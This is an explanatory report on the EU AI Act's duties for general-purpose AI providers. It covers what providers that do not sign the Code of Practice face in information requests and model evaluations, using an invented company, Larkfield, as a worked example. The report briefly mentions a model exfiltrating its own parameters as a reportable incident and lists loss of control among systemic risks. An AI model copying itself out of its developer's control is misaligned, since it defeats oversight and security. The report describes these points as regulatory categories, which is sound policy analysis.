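# Information requests and model evaluation access for AI providers that do not sign the EU code of practice

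## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and the code of practice

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter V places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the Union. These are the large models that underlie chatbots, image generators and much other software. The European Commission, the Union's executive, supervises these companies through its AI Office. A company may show that it meets its duties by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document published in July 2025, or by other means. Companies that do not sign still have all the same duties, and the Commission has said that it may send them more requests for information and for access to test their models.

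### Which models and which companies

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping fall outside the definition until the company puts them on the market. The European Commission explains on its help pages for the Act that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an "AI system", and that systems have their own rules. A chatbot, for example, is a system, while Chapter V covers the model inside it.

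"Significant generality" is hard for a company to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), hereafter the Guidelines, set a numerical threshold. Under this indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers) and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of training examples, so one figure reflects both. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large body of data typically takes about 10^23 operations.

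The Commission admits that this criterion can mislead in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech is well above the compute threshold and produces text, but it is not a general-purpose model because it performs one narrow task. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks.

The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. The provider can be based in any country. It can place a model on the market by offering it for download, letting other companies' software call it over the internet, or building it into a website or phone app. The European Commission reads the Act as also covering purely internal use if the model runs a process that is essential to a service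 for others. A developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository remains the provider. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant, which the Commission's rule of thumb defines as using more than a third of the original training compute. Most firms that adapt an existing model therefore stay outside Chapter V.

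The Act places heavier duties on providers of a much smaller group of models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the Union market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gave examples: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber operations and harmful manipulation.

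Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. In practice, classification depends mostly on training compute. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the indicative threshold for general-purpose models. This total includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data.

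A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers allocate computing power in advance, the duty can arise before training has finished. When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It cannot rely on its safeguards to show this, because the Commission takes the view that a model with good mitigations still poses the risks they address. The group of models covered can change over time, because what counts as "most advanced" changes and the Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

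### What every provider owes, and what the largest owe besides

Article 53 contains the duties common to all providers. Each must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
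- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rightsholders' reservations against the mining of their works;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

The documentation duty has the most bearing on what the Commission can later request. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. A provider must keep this documentation even if no one asks for it, so it should not need to write anything new to answer a request for it.

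Providers must also cooperate with the Commission and national authorities as necessary, and those based outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it before they put a model on the market. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters, architecture and usage information is exempt from the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative. It must still meet the copyright policy and training summary requirements. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

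Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and the evaluation must include adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model do harm or break its own safeguards. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. They must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also secure the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. The European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, including the exfiltration of a model's parameters, even when the model itself exfiltrates them.

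### The AI Office and its four powers

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, enforces Chapter V. Under Article 3, every reference in the Act to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. The Office has no separate legal standing as a regulator, so a company that contests one of its decisions is contesting a decision of the Commission.

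Four powers back the duties:

- Article 91: the Commission may request documents and information.
- Article 92: it may evaluate a model, and may demand access in order to do so.
- Article 93: it may require measures, from mitigation of a risk to recall of the model.
- Article 101: it may fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers apply to signatories and non-signatories alike. Providers have had to comply with their duties since 2 August 2025, with a longer deadline for models already on the market by then, but the European Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. The Commission warned providers that the duties applied throughout that first year, even though no one could yet fine them for a breach.

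### The Code

The Act states these duties briefly and in general terms. The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk, for example, gives providers little guidance on which tests to run or when to stop a release. The legislature left that detail to codes of practice, which Article 56 tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating. The Office "may invite" providers to adhere to a code but cannot compel them to.

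Work on the Code started in July 2024. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting. More than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and the Member States took part. The three rounds of consultation included over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the statutory deadline of 2 May and just over three weeks before the duties began to apply.

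The Code of Practice has three chapters. The Transparency chapter supplies a standard form for recording the documentation that Article 53 requires, and the Copyright chapter offers practical steps for the copyright policy. Both are open to every provider. The Safety and Security chapter sets out practices for managing systemic risk and concerns only the few companies that Article 55 covers. A provider can sign some chapters and not others, but it then loses the benefit of the Code for the duties addressed in the chapters it has not signed. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the Member States sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

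In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, as the trade-news site PPC Land reported at the time.

Signing the Code has limited legal effect. The European Commission states that the Code neither creates nor extends obligations, so signatories must comply with the same Articles 53 and 55 as other providers. Signing also does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, which would require the Commission to start by assuming that the provider complies. Under Article 53, only a harmonised European standard carries that presumption, and the Code is a stopgap until such standards exist. A signatory may "rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance,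 while a provider that does not rely on it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means", which the Commission then assesses.

### Four texts of unequal force

Much of the argument about non-signatories depends on which document a rule comes from. The fourth relevant document, alongside the Act, the Guidelines and the Code, is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), hereafter the Implementing Regulation. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026 using its powers under the Act, and it binds providers directly.

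| Text | Adopted or written by | Date | Force | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Parliament and Council | 13 June 2024 | Binding | Duties of providers, powers of the Commission |
| Implementing Regulation | European Commission | 20 July 2026 | Binding | Procedure for model evaluations and fines |
| Guidelines | European Commission | 18 July 2025 | Not binding | The Commission's interpretation of the Act |
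| Code | Thirteen independent experts | 10 July 2025 | Voluntary | Measures for demonstrating compliance |

The Implementing Regulation's stated scope covers only evaluations under Article 92 and proceedings that may end in a fine under Article 101. It does not include requests for information under Article 91, so providers must look to the Act itself for those. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an online edition of the text by a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk, gives 10 August 2026 as the date the regulation entered into force. The Commission therefore had the power to evaluate models for eight days before the detailed procedure for doing so was in force.

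The European Commission says in its Guidelines that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also says that it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines. Disregarding them is not itself against the law, but a provider that disagrees with them should expect a dispute with the Commission, which can fine it.

The Guidelines are out of date on one point. They describe a power of the Commission to approve a code by a formal act and so give it "general validity within the Union", which could have given the Code legal weight beyond its signatories. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, replaced the paragraph that contained this power. Under the new wording, the Commission only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its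 assessment. Article 53 still uses the phrase "approved code of practice", although the Act no longer provides for a formal act of approval. The Commission can still lay down common rules for all providers, but only if no code was ready in time or if the AI Office finds the existing one inadequate. The amendments did not change the duties in Articles 53 and 55 or the four enforcement powers.

A provider may lawfully decline to sign the code, and the Commission cannot fine it for that alone. The Commission warns in its non-binding Guidelines that non-signatories may face more requests for information and access, but the powers behind those requests are binding. This report examines what follows from not signing, both in law and in how the Commission has used those powers since August 2026.

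## What it means not to sign, and how a non-signatory shows compliance

Paragraph 95 of the Guidelines sets out what the European Commission expects of providers that do not sign the Code. The answers on signing in the Commission's *General FAQ* repeat it almost word for word.

### Paragraph 95, clause by clause

In the opening clause, the European Commission expects providers that do not adhere to an adequate code to demonstrate compliance "via other adequate means". This restates the Act, so it binds providers whatever the status of the Guidelines. Neither the Act nor the Guidelines define "adequate", and the Act has no procedure for approving a provider's own system in advance. The Commission and the AI Board have found the Code adequate, so a signatory mainly has to show that it followed the Code. A non-signatory has to show that it followed its own measures and that they are adequate.

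Under the Guidelines, non-signatories also "will have to report" their measures to the AI Office. This is the firmest wording in the paragraph, but it has a less direct basis in the Act. Article 53 requires a provider to hand over its technical documentation on request and to demonstrate its alternative means of compliance for the Commission to assess, but it sets no date, form or frequency for reports. A provider could argue that it need not send anything until the Office asks, though it would gain little because the Office can simply ask. For models with systemic risk, the Commission states elsewhere in the Guidelines that it expects "proactive reporting" whether or not the provider relies on a code.

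The provider should then explain why its measures are enough, "for instance" through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. The law firm Paul, Weiss went somewhat further than the Commission's wording, telling clients that non-signatories "should" conduct one. A provider could instead explain how it meets each duty in Articles 53 and 55, or point to technical standards that it follows, which the AI Office may take into account. A gap analysis has a practical advantage because the Office knows the Code well and can see at once where a provider departs from it.

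The drawback for providers is that they are judged against the Code even if they rejected it. Some evidence suggests that the AI Office sees it this way. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, concludes from the requests of August 2026 that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler founded Prighter, a firm that represents AI providers in the Union, so he knows the Office's practice first-hand, but his firm also makes its money from this kind of work. Legally, departing from the Code is still not a breach in itself.

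The paragraph ends with the warning that non-signatories "may also be subject to a larger number of requests" for information and for evaluation access throughout the model lifecycle. This wording does not commit the Commission to making more requests, and the paragraph gives no figure or baseline and does not say what would trigger an extra request. The stated reason is that the AI Office "will have less of an understanding" of how these providers comply and will typically need more detail, including about changes they make to their models.

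On this reasoning, the extra requests fill a gap in the Office's knowledge and are not a penalty for refusing to sign. If a non-signatory volunteers a full account of its measures, the Office should therefore have less reason to ask for more, though the Commission does not promise fewer requests to providers that report well. The reasoning also fits requests for information better than requests for access, because documents can show how a company complies, while testing mainly shows what the model can do. The Office may want to know that about a signatory's model as well.

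### Four positions a provider can take

A provider can sign the Code, follow it, do both, or do neither. These four positions have different consequences under paragraphs 94 and 95.

A full signatory shows compliance by adhering to the Code, and the European Commission says it will focus its enforcement on monitoring that adherence. A company with no systemic-risk model loses nothing by not signing the Safety and Security chapter, since Article 55 does not apply to it. If it signs that chapter anyway, the Commission expects it to name the models the chapter will cover.

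A *partial signatory* loses the benefit of the Code for the chapters it does not sign. The Commission has not said whether such a company should expect more requests on all its duties or only on the duties in those chapters. The second reading fits the stated reason better. If a company has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the Office should understand its risk management as well as it does a full signatory's, and any extra questions should concern documentation and copyright.

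A non-signatory that follows the Code's measures anyway would apparently still have to report and explain them, though its gap analysis would be short. Paragraph 95 concerns providers that do not "adhere" to a code. In ordinary English, a company can adhere to a document without signing it, but the European Commission does not seem to use the word that way, since its page about the Code offers the benefit to providers "who voluntarily sign it". Such a company does most of a signatory's work without the procedural advantage, but it can drop or change a measure without breaking a public commitment.

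A *non-signatory with its own system* must itself provide the full explanation of how it complies, and paragraph 95 fits this case best. The provider's system may be as strict as the Code or stricter, but the AI Office cannot know that until it has seen the evidence.

A provider can change its position, since there is no deadline for signing and a signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and, if the text changes, invite signatories to sign the new version, so a company that signed in 2025 would have to decide again.

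### A worked gap analysis

Larkfield, an invented company, offers a chatbot model in the Union and has not signed the Code. Training the model took 3 × 10^25 operations, so the law presumes systemic risk and both Article 53 and Article 55 apply. The table shows three entries from Larkfield's gap analysis, one for each chapter of the Code.

The first entry comes from the Transparency chapter, which consists of three measures and a standard Model Documentation Form (Oliver and Bommasani, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, 2025). Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*, a lawyers' summary, adds that signatories prepare the documentation before release and keep old versions. The second entry, on rightsholders' reservations, comes from the Copyright chapter. The third is Measure 8.1 of the Safety and Security chapter, which requires a provider to allocate four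 responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026).

| Measure in the Code | What Larkfield does instead | What the AI Office would still need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency: prepare model documentation before release, keep it current and keep old versions | Engineers record the same information on an internal site and overwrite it after each update | What did the record contain on the day of release? Which later updates changed what the model can do? |
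| Copyright: respect rightsholders' reservations when collecting training data | Larkfield's own crawler obeys the files in which websites state what crawlers may copy. Data brokers supply 40% of the text, under contracts that promise "lawful collection" | How did the brokers detect reservations? Did Larkfield check a sample? |
| Safety and Security: allocate four separate risk responsibilities | One committee, under the head of research, assesses risks, approves releases and monitors the model. An outside auditor reviews its work once a year | Who can overrule the head of research? Does the auditor see test results before a release or only afterwards? |

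Of these three gaps, the copyright gap is the most serious legally, because Article 53 itself requires a policy for identifying and respecting reservations of rights. If Larkfield cannot say how its brokers handled these reservations, the Commission could doubt whether it complies with the Act, whatever the Code contains. Larkfield would have to check its suppliers to fix this, because promising to obey the Code would not be enough.

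Larkfield's documentation is up to date, as Article 53 requires, but it shows only the latest state of the model. Larkfield can argue that the Act does not expressly require it to keep old versions. Yet this gap could produce the most requests over time, since the Office has said that it needs to know about modifications. Keeping dated copies would take the company little effort and would prevent many of these requests.

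Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk but does not specify who in the company should do it, so Larkfield can defend its committee on the merits. Larkfield's auditor performs something like the assurance role. The weak point is that the person who wants to release the model also oversees the decision on whether it is safe.

The standard Larkfield would compare itself with is not entirely clear. The Commission's October 2026 report on these responsibilities focuses on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and it supplies a detailed checklist, which also helps a non-signatory like Larkfield see more precisely what the measure involves. The report also relates the measure to best practice in other safety-critical industries, so Larkfield would need a reason for departing from it beyond not having signed. A signatory describes its allocation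 of responsibilities in its Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risk, while Larkfield would have to write its own account.

### Who has signed

Apart from the large American developers and Mistral AI, most of the 21 full signatories on the European Commission's list of September 2026 are smaller or more specialised companies. They include Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. IBM has also signed. The Commission warns that new signatures may take some time to appear on the list.

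The list has shrunk by a net five companies since the Commission first published it, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26. The Commission does not explain the change on its page. The best-known developers that Euronews named, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, are all still listed, so the drop does not reflect a withdrawal by the companies with the most capable models.

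Meta has not changed its position on the general-purpose Code. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the Muse Spark model, dated 8 July 2026, the company answered "No" when asked whether it had signed. In the same month, Reinisch (2026) announced on Meta's behalf, in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, that it would sign a separate code, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content, not the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A year earlier, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, had said that Europe was on the wrong path with AI (The Next Web, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

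xAI remains the only partial signatory on the list. The Commission states the consequence next to its name: it must show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties by alternative adequate means.

No major Chinese developer appears on the list of signatories. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Tencent are absent. Several companies outside China that publish general-purpose models are also absent, including NVIDIA, Hugging Face, Adobe, Midjourney and Thinking Machines. Non-signatories are a mixed group, so Meta's public objections to the Code are weak evidence of why the others did not sign.

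### What non-signatories have published

Providers report their measures to the AI Office but have no duty to publish the report. The public evidence comes mostly from the training summaries that Article 53 requires of all providers. The Code does not cover this duty, so publishing a summary is no substitute for following the Code. In one part of the Commission's template for the summaries, however, providers are asked whether they have signed the Code with its copyright commitments, and all of them are asked to describe how they respect reservations of rights, including the opt-out protocols they honour.

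The answers give little detail. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), xAI ticks "No" and writes that it "respects opt-out signals". Its one example is that it does not train on posts by X users who have opted out. X is xAI's sister platform, so the example does not help a newspaper or a photographer whose work is on another website. xAI names no protocol that its crawler obeys. Meta writes only that its policy is to provide information about its crawlers on a page for developers, and that this page may change. Elsewhere in the form, it states that its crawlers "are designed to respect standard web protocols", without naming them. If either company has sent the AI Office nothing more, the Office would have to ask it almost everything it would ask Larkfield about copyright.

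Researchers at Trinity College Dublin have graded these summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit (2026), who developed the grading method with a colleague, found early in the year that no major provider had published one, more than six months after the template appeared. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) lists 39 summaries found by 7 August, only one of them from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. The later list in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has 80, including summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for missing summaries in late August, which may have prompted some of the additions, though the dates alone cannot prove it.

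| Provider | Position on the Code, September 2026 | Public training summary in the lab's later list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed | Yes, for some models |
| xAI | Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | Yes |
| Meta | Not signed | Yes |
| ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent | Not signed | Yes |
| Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot | Not signed | None listed |
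| Adobe, Hugging Face, Midjourney, NVIDIA, Thinking Machines | Not signed | Yes |

Signatories did not consistently receive better grades than non-signatories. AI Accountability Lab gave Meta's Muse Spark a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) explains that Meta lost points for linking to other pages for key information. Grok 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 each received a C on both measures. DeepSeek-V4 received a D+ on both, but Microsoft, a signatory, had the lowest pair of grades, for its Phi-4 model. Hugging Face, which has not signed, earned a B+ on both.

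The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary and lack one, all from signatories. The absence of non-signatories probably reflects where the lab has searched so far, since it calls the analysis preliminary and the list omits Alibaba and Moonshot, for which it has found no summaries either. It is safer to infer that outsiders can learn little from a signature about how well a company performs this duty than to infer that signatories perform it worse.

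The most complete public record from a non-signatory is for Apertus, an open model from Swiss public institutions. *Apertus*, an announcement by EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, describes the release of the model's training code, datasets and weights (including intermediate versions). The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) has since published a summary for version 1.5 on the EU template, which the lab graded B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness. According to a personal blog post, *apertus why fully open matters more* (2026), the model's accompanying page also links to an "EU Code of Practice" document. If that document maps the project's practices onto the Code, the project is an example of using the Code without signing it.

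Such openness is one possible form of alternative adequate means, since the AI Office can check many facts without sending a request. A company that treats its training data as a trade secret can hardly use this approach. Openness also does little to show compliance with the duties in Article 55, for which the Office needs to know how a provider assesses risks and secures its model.

The Chinese developers have published less. On its *Terms & Policy* page, MiniMax (2026) says it provides a summary for its M3 model to support customers who want to use the model in the Union, and names Mätzler's firm Prighter as its representative. DeepSeek states in its V4 model card that it strictly complies with intellectual property law, but describes its sources in general terms. Such an assurance gives a conclusion without the steps that lead to it, which a gap analysis is supposed to supply.

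No non-signatory appears to have published a gap analysis, though some may have sent one to the AI Office in confidence. Until one becomes public or the Commission rules on one, each company has to find out separately what counts as adequate. Signatories avoid this problem because they all work from the same public text.

### How harmonised standards would change the choice

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, carry a presumption of conformity that the Code lacks. If a provider complied with one, the Commission would need grounds to conclude that the provider had not met the duties the standard covers.

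A standard would therefore put a non-signatory in a better position than the Code puts a signatory, because the non-signatory would only have to prove that its measures conform to the standard, not that they are adequate. If a standard covered only risk management, Larkfield could reorganise its committee to conform and rely on the presumption for that duty, but it would still need a gap analysis or some other explanation for its problems with documentation and copyright.

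Signatories would also have to reconsider their approach once a standard covered the same subjects as a chapter of the Code. The standard would offer stronger legal protection than the chapter, so a company might prefer to follow the standard or both. In 2025, Paul, Weiss called the Code "the only safe harbour that exists". That overstated the protection even then, since signing does not protect a provider from a finding that it broke the Act. With a standard in place, the Code would also no longer be the only recognised way to show compliance.

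It is less clear whether the warning about extra requests applies to a provider that follows a standard but no code. This provider still fits the literal description in paragraph 95, but the Commission has not said whether it would treat such a provider as a non-signatory. The presumption would give the Commission a starting point for its assessment, but it would not show the AI Office what the company had done or how it had changed its model since. The Office could still request documents and test the model. If the standards arrive late or prove unsatisfactory, the Commission may adopt common specifications instead through a binding act. Either the standards or the specifications would give a company such as Meta recognised technical rules to follow without signing a code it has publicly rejected.

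## What signatories report and how they are supervised

Signatories with a systemic-risk model commit to sending the AI Office a long series of reports. Other signatories send it almost nothing unless asked, so the Office may know little more about them than about non-signatories.

### Documentation that every signatory keeps

The *Transparency Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, requires a signatory to have documented its model by the time it places the model on the market. The signatory can use the standard Model Documentation Form, which indicates whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The signatory keeps the completed form rather than submitting it. To obtain any of the contents, the Office must make a request under Article 91, or under Article 75(3) when a national authority needs the information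 to check a high-risk system built on the model. The signatory supplies the latest version by the date in the request and keeps older versions for ten years after release.

According to the chapter's introduction, each request will state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items "strictly necessary" for the Office's tasks. But the Commission has not signed the Code, so a company that wanted to resist a broad request would have a stronger case if it relied on the Act.

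The Copyright chapter does not involve regular reports either. Signatories commit to drawing up a copyright policy, keeping it up to date and implementing it, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

For most smaller signatories, the Code gives the Office little information beyond what it could request from any provider under Article 53. A small non-signatory may report more without being asked, because it is expected to report its measures under the Guidelines. With a small signatory, the Office has the advantage of knowing which measures the company has promised to follow.

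### The framework and the model report

The Safety and Security chapter is much more demanding. The table lists what a signatory with a systemic-risk model gives the Office. It is based on the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* and, for the first row, the Transparency chapter.

| What the signatory provides | When | Must the AI Office ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Ready at release, supplied by the date in the request | Yes |
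| Safety and Security Framework and its updates | Within five business days of internal approval | No |
| Safety and Security Model Report | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | No |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of approval, and at least every six months for the most capable models | No |
| Serious-incident reports | First report within 2 to 15 days, then at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved | No |
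| Reports by external evaluators | With the Model Report, if available | No |
| Detailed records of architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations | Kept for at least ten years after release | Yes |

The *framework* describes how the company manages systemic risk across all its models. It defines tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and describes the protections required at each tier. It also estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached, which gives the Office some warning of more dangerous models. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model and at least two weeks before release. It reassesses the framework every year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works.

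The *Model Report* covers one model or several closely related ones. In it, the company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company also includes all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and explains how it ran and scored the tests. For each evaluation, it adds at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and it must supply more if the Office asks. The Office can use these samples to check some of the scoring itself, although five is few for a test with hundreds of tasks.

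The Code does not require the Office to approve a model before release. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send the full report up to three weeks after release. In that case it must provide, without delay, an interim report with its justification for release and any changes to the wider risk landscape, but most of the test results can wait for the full report.

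A signatory must update the report when something materially undermines its justification, such as a serious incident or a new capability. If the signatory changes the model deliberately, it must finish the update before the changed version reaches the market. A signatory can skip the six-monthly update for the most capable models if the model has not changed, if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To meet that last condition, the model must, among other things, score no higher than the assessed model on relevant benchmarks.

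### Serious incidents

For signatories, the Code turns the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

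The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response, and the analysis of root causes can follow. The company sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for companies not to report.

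Non-signatories have the same legal duty to report but no fixed deadline. The Commission could still use the Code's deadlines as a benchmark for "undue delay", and a non-signatory that took a month to report a stolen model would struggle to explain why it needed so much longer than the Code allows.

### Independent external evaluations

The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model's systemic risks before release, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The company can also proceed without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. In its Model Report, the company includes the evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality permits, or explains why there are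 none.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Evaluators can also see the model's chains of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering. The company normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The Code does not require evaluators to send these findings to the AI Office, but a serious finding could oblige the company to update its Model Report.

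These evaluations are separate from the Commission's own power to test models under Article 92. The company chooses the evaluators, whose work may vary in quality. In its Guidelines, the European Commission (2025) acknowledges that external evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent. A signatory's Model Report can therefore reduce, but not remove, the Office's need to run its own tests.

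### Larkfield's calendar if it had signed

Suppose Larkfield, the invented non-signatory in the gap analysis above, signs the Code, notifies the Commission of a new systemic-risk model on 3 May 2027 and plans to release it on 6 September. Larkfield must approve its framework by 31 May and give the AI Office access to it within five business days, by 7 June. The Model Report is due on 6 September. If the Office accepts that Larkfield is acting in good faith, Larkfield can send an interim report at release and the full one by 27 September.

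On 10 October, Larkfield discovers that an intruder has copied the model's parameters. It sends its first incident report on 15 October, the last day allowed, and an update by 12 November. If it resolves the incident on 1 December, the final report is due by 30 January 2028. By then the Office has received at least six documents without requesting any. Larkfield has probably also had to update its Model Report because of the theft.

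As a non-signatory, Larkfield would still have to notify the Commission of the model and report the theft, but its reports on risk management would have no set contents or dates. The Office might receive as much information as it would from a signatory, or it might receive a short letter and have to request the rest.

The reports are useful only if the Office has enough qualified staff to read them. The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter said in July 2025 that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years, and supported expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. If the unit is too small, it could know much less about signatories than the volume of reports suggests.

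### What the Commission offers in return

In paragraph 94 of the Guidelines, the European Commission promises to focus on signatories' adherence to the Code, so a signatory knows in advance what the Office will check. Larkfield, by contrast, could spend months defending its single risk committee without knowing what would satisfy the Office.

This focus also disadvantages signatories, since the Code is more specific than the Act. A signatory has promised to report a cybersecurity breach within five days, while a non-signatory can argue that eight days was not an undue delay. Missing the five-day deadline weakens a signatory's main evidence that it complies with the Act, although it does not in itself violate the Act.

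The Commission also offers signatories "increased trust", on the grounds that they will be open about their measures. It does not define this trust or attach any right to it, such as a limit on the number of requests. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) also advertised "reduced administrative burden". For a company with a systemic-risk model, this plausibly means less work to prove that its methods are adequate, but hardly less paperwork, given the reports it must send.

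Signatories also received some leniency at the start. The European Commission said in its answers on signing that a company that had not implemented every commitment right after signing would not necessarily have broken the Code. The AI Office would consider the company to be acting in good faith and help it comply. The Commission set no end date for this leniency, but justified it by the Code's recent publication, a reason that was much weaker by late 2026. A company that signed now could still argue that it needed time, especially for the cybersecurity measures, which the Commission used as its example.

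Non-signatories also received help in the first year. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* promised support for all providers, "especially" signatories. The full Guidelines invite any provider that expects difficulties to contact the Office, and promise particular consideration to companies releasing their first systemic-risk model. Mätzler, whose firm represents the non-signatory MiniMax, describes supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". He does not compare signatories with non-signatories, but nothing in his account suggests that the Office was hostile to companies that had not signed.

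### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories can also discuss the Code with their supervisor, the AI Office, in the Signatory Taskforce. According to the European Commission, signatories established the group, which the Office chairs, to help them apply the Code coherently. The group's Vademecum contains its rules of procedure and list of members. When the Office announced the group in early 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reported that the group aimed to support companies as they prepared for enforcement.

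At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Office explained to members how companies can assess systemic risk using data on the way people use a released model, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The Office also went through the copyright measure on web crawlers, which requires signatories to enable rightsholders to find out which crawlers collect training data and whether they obey websites' instructions in robots.txt files.

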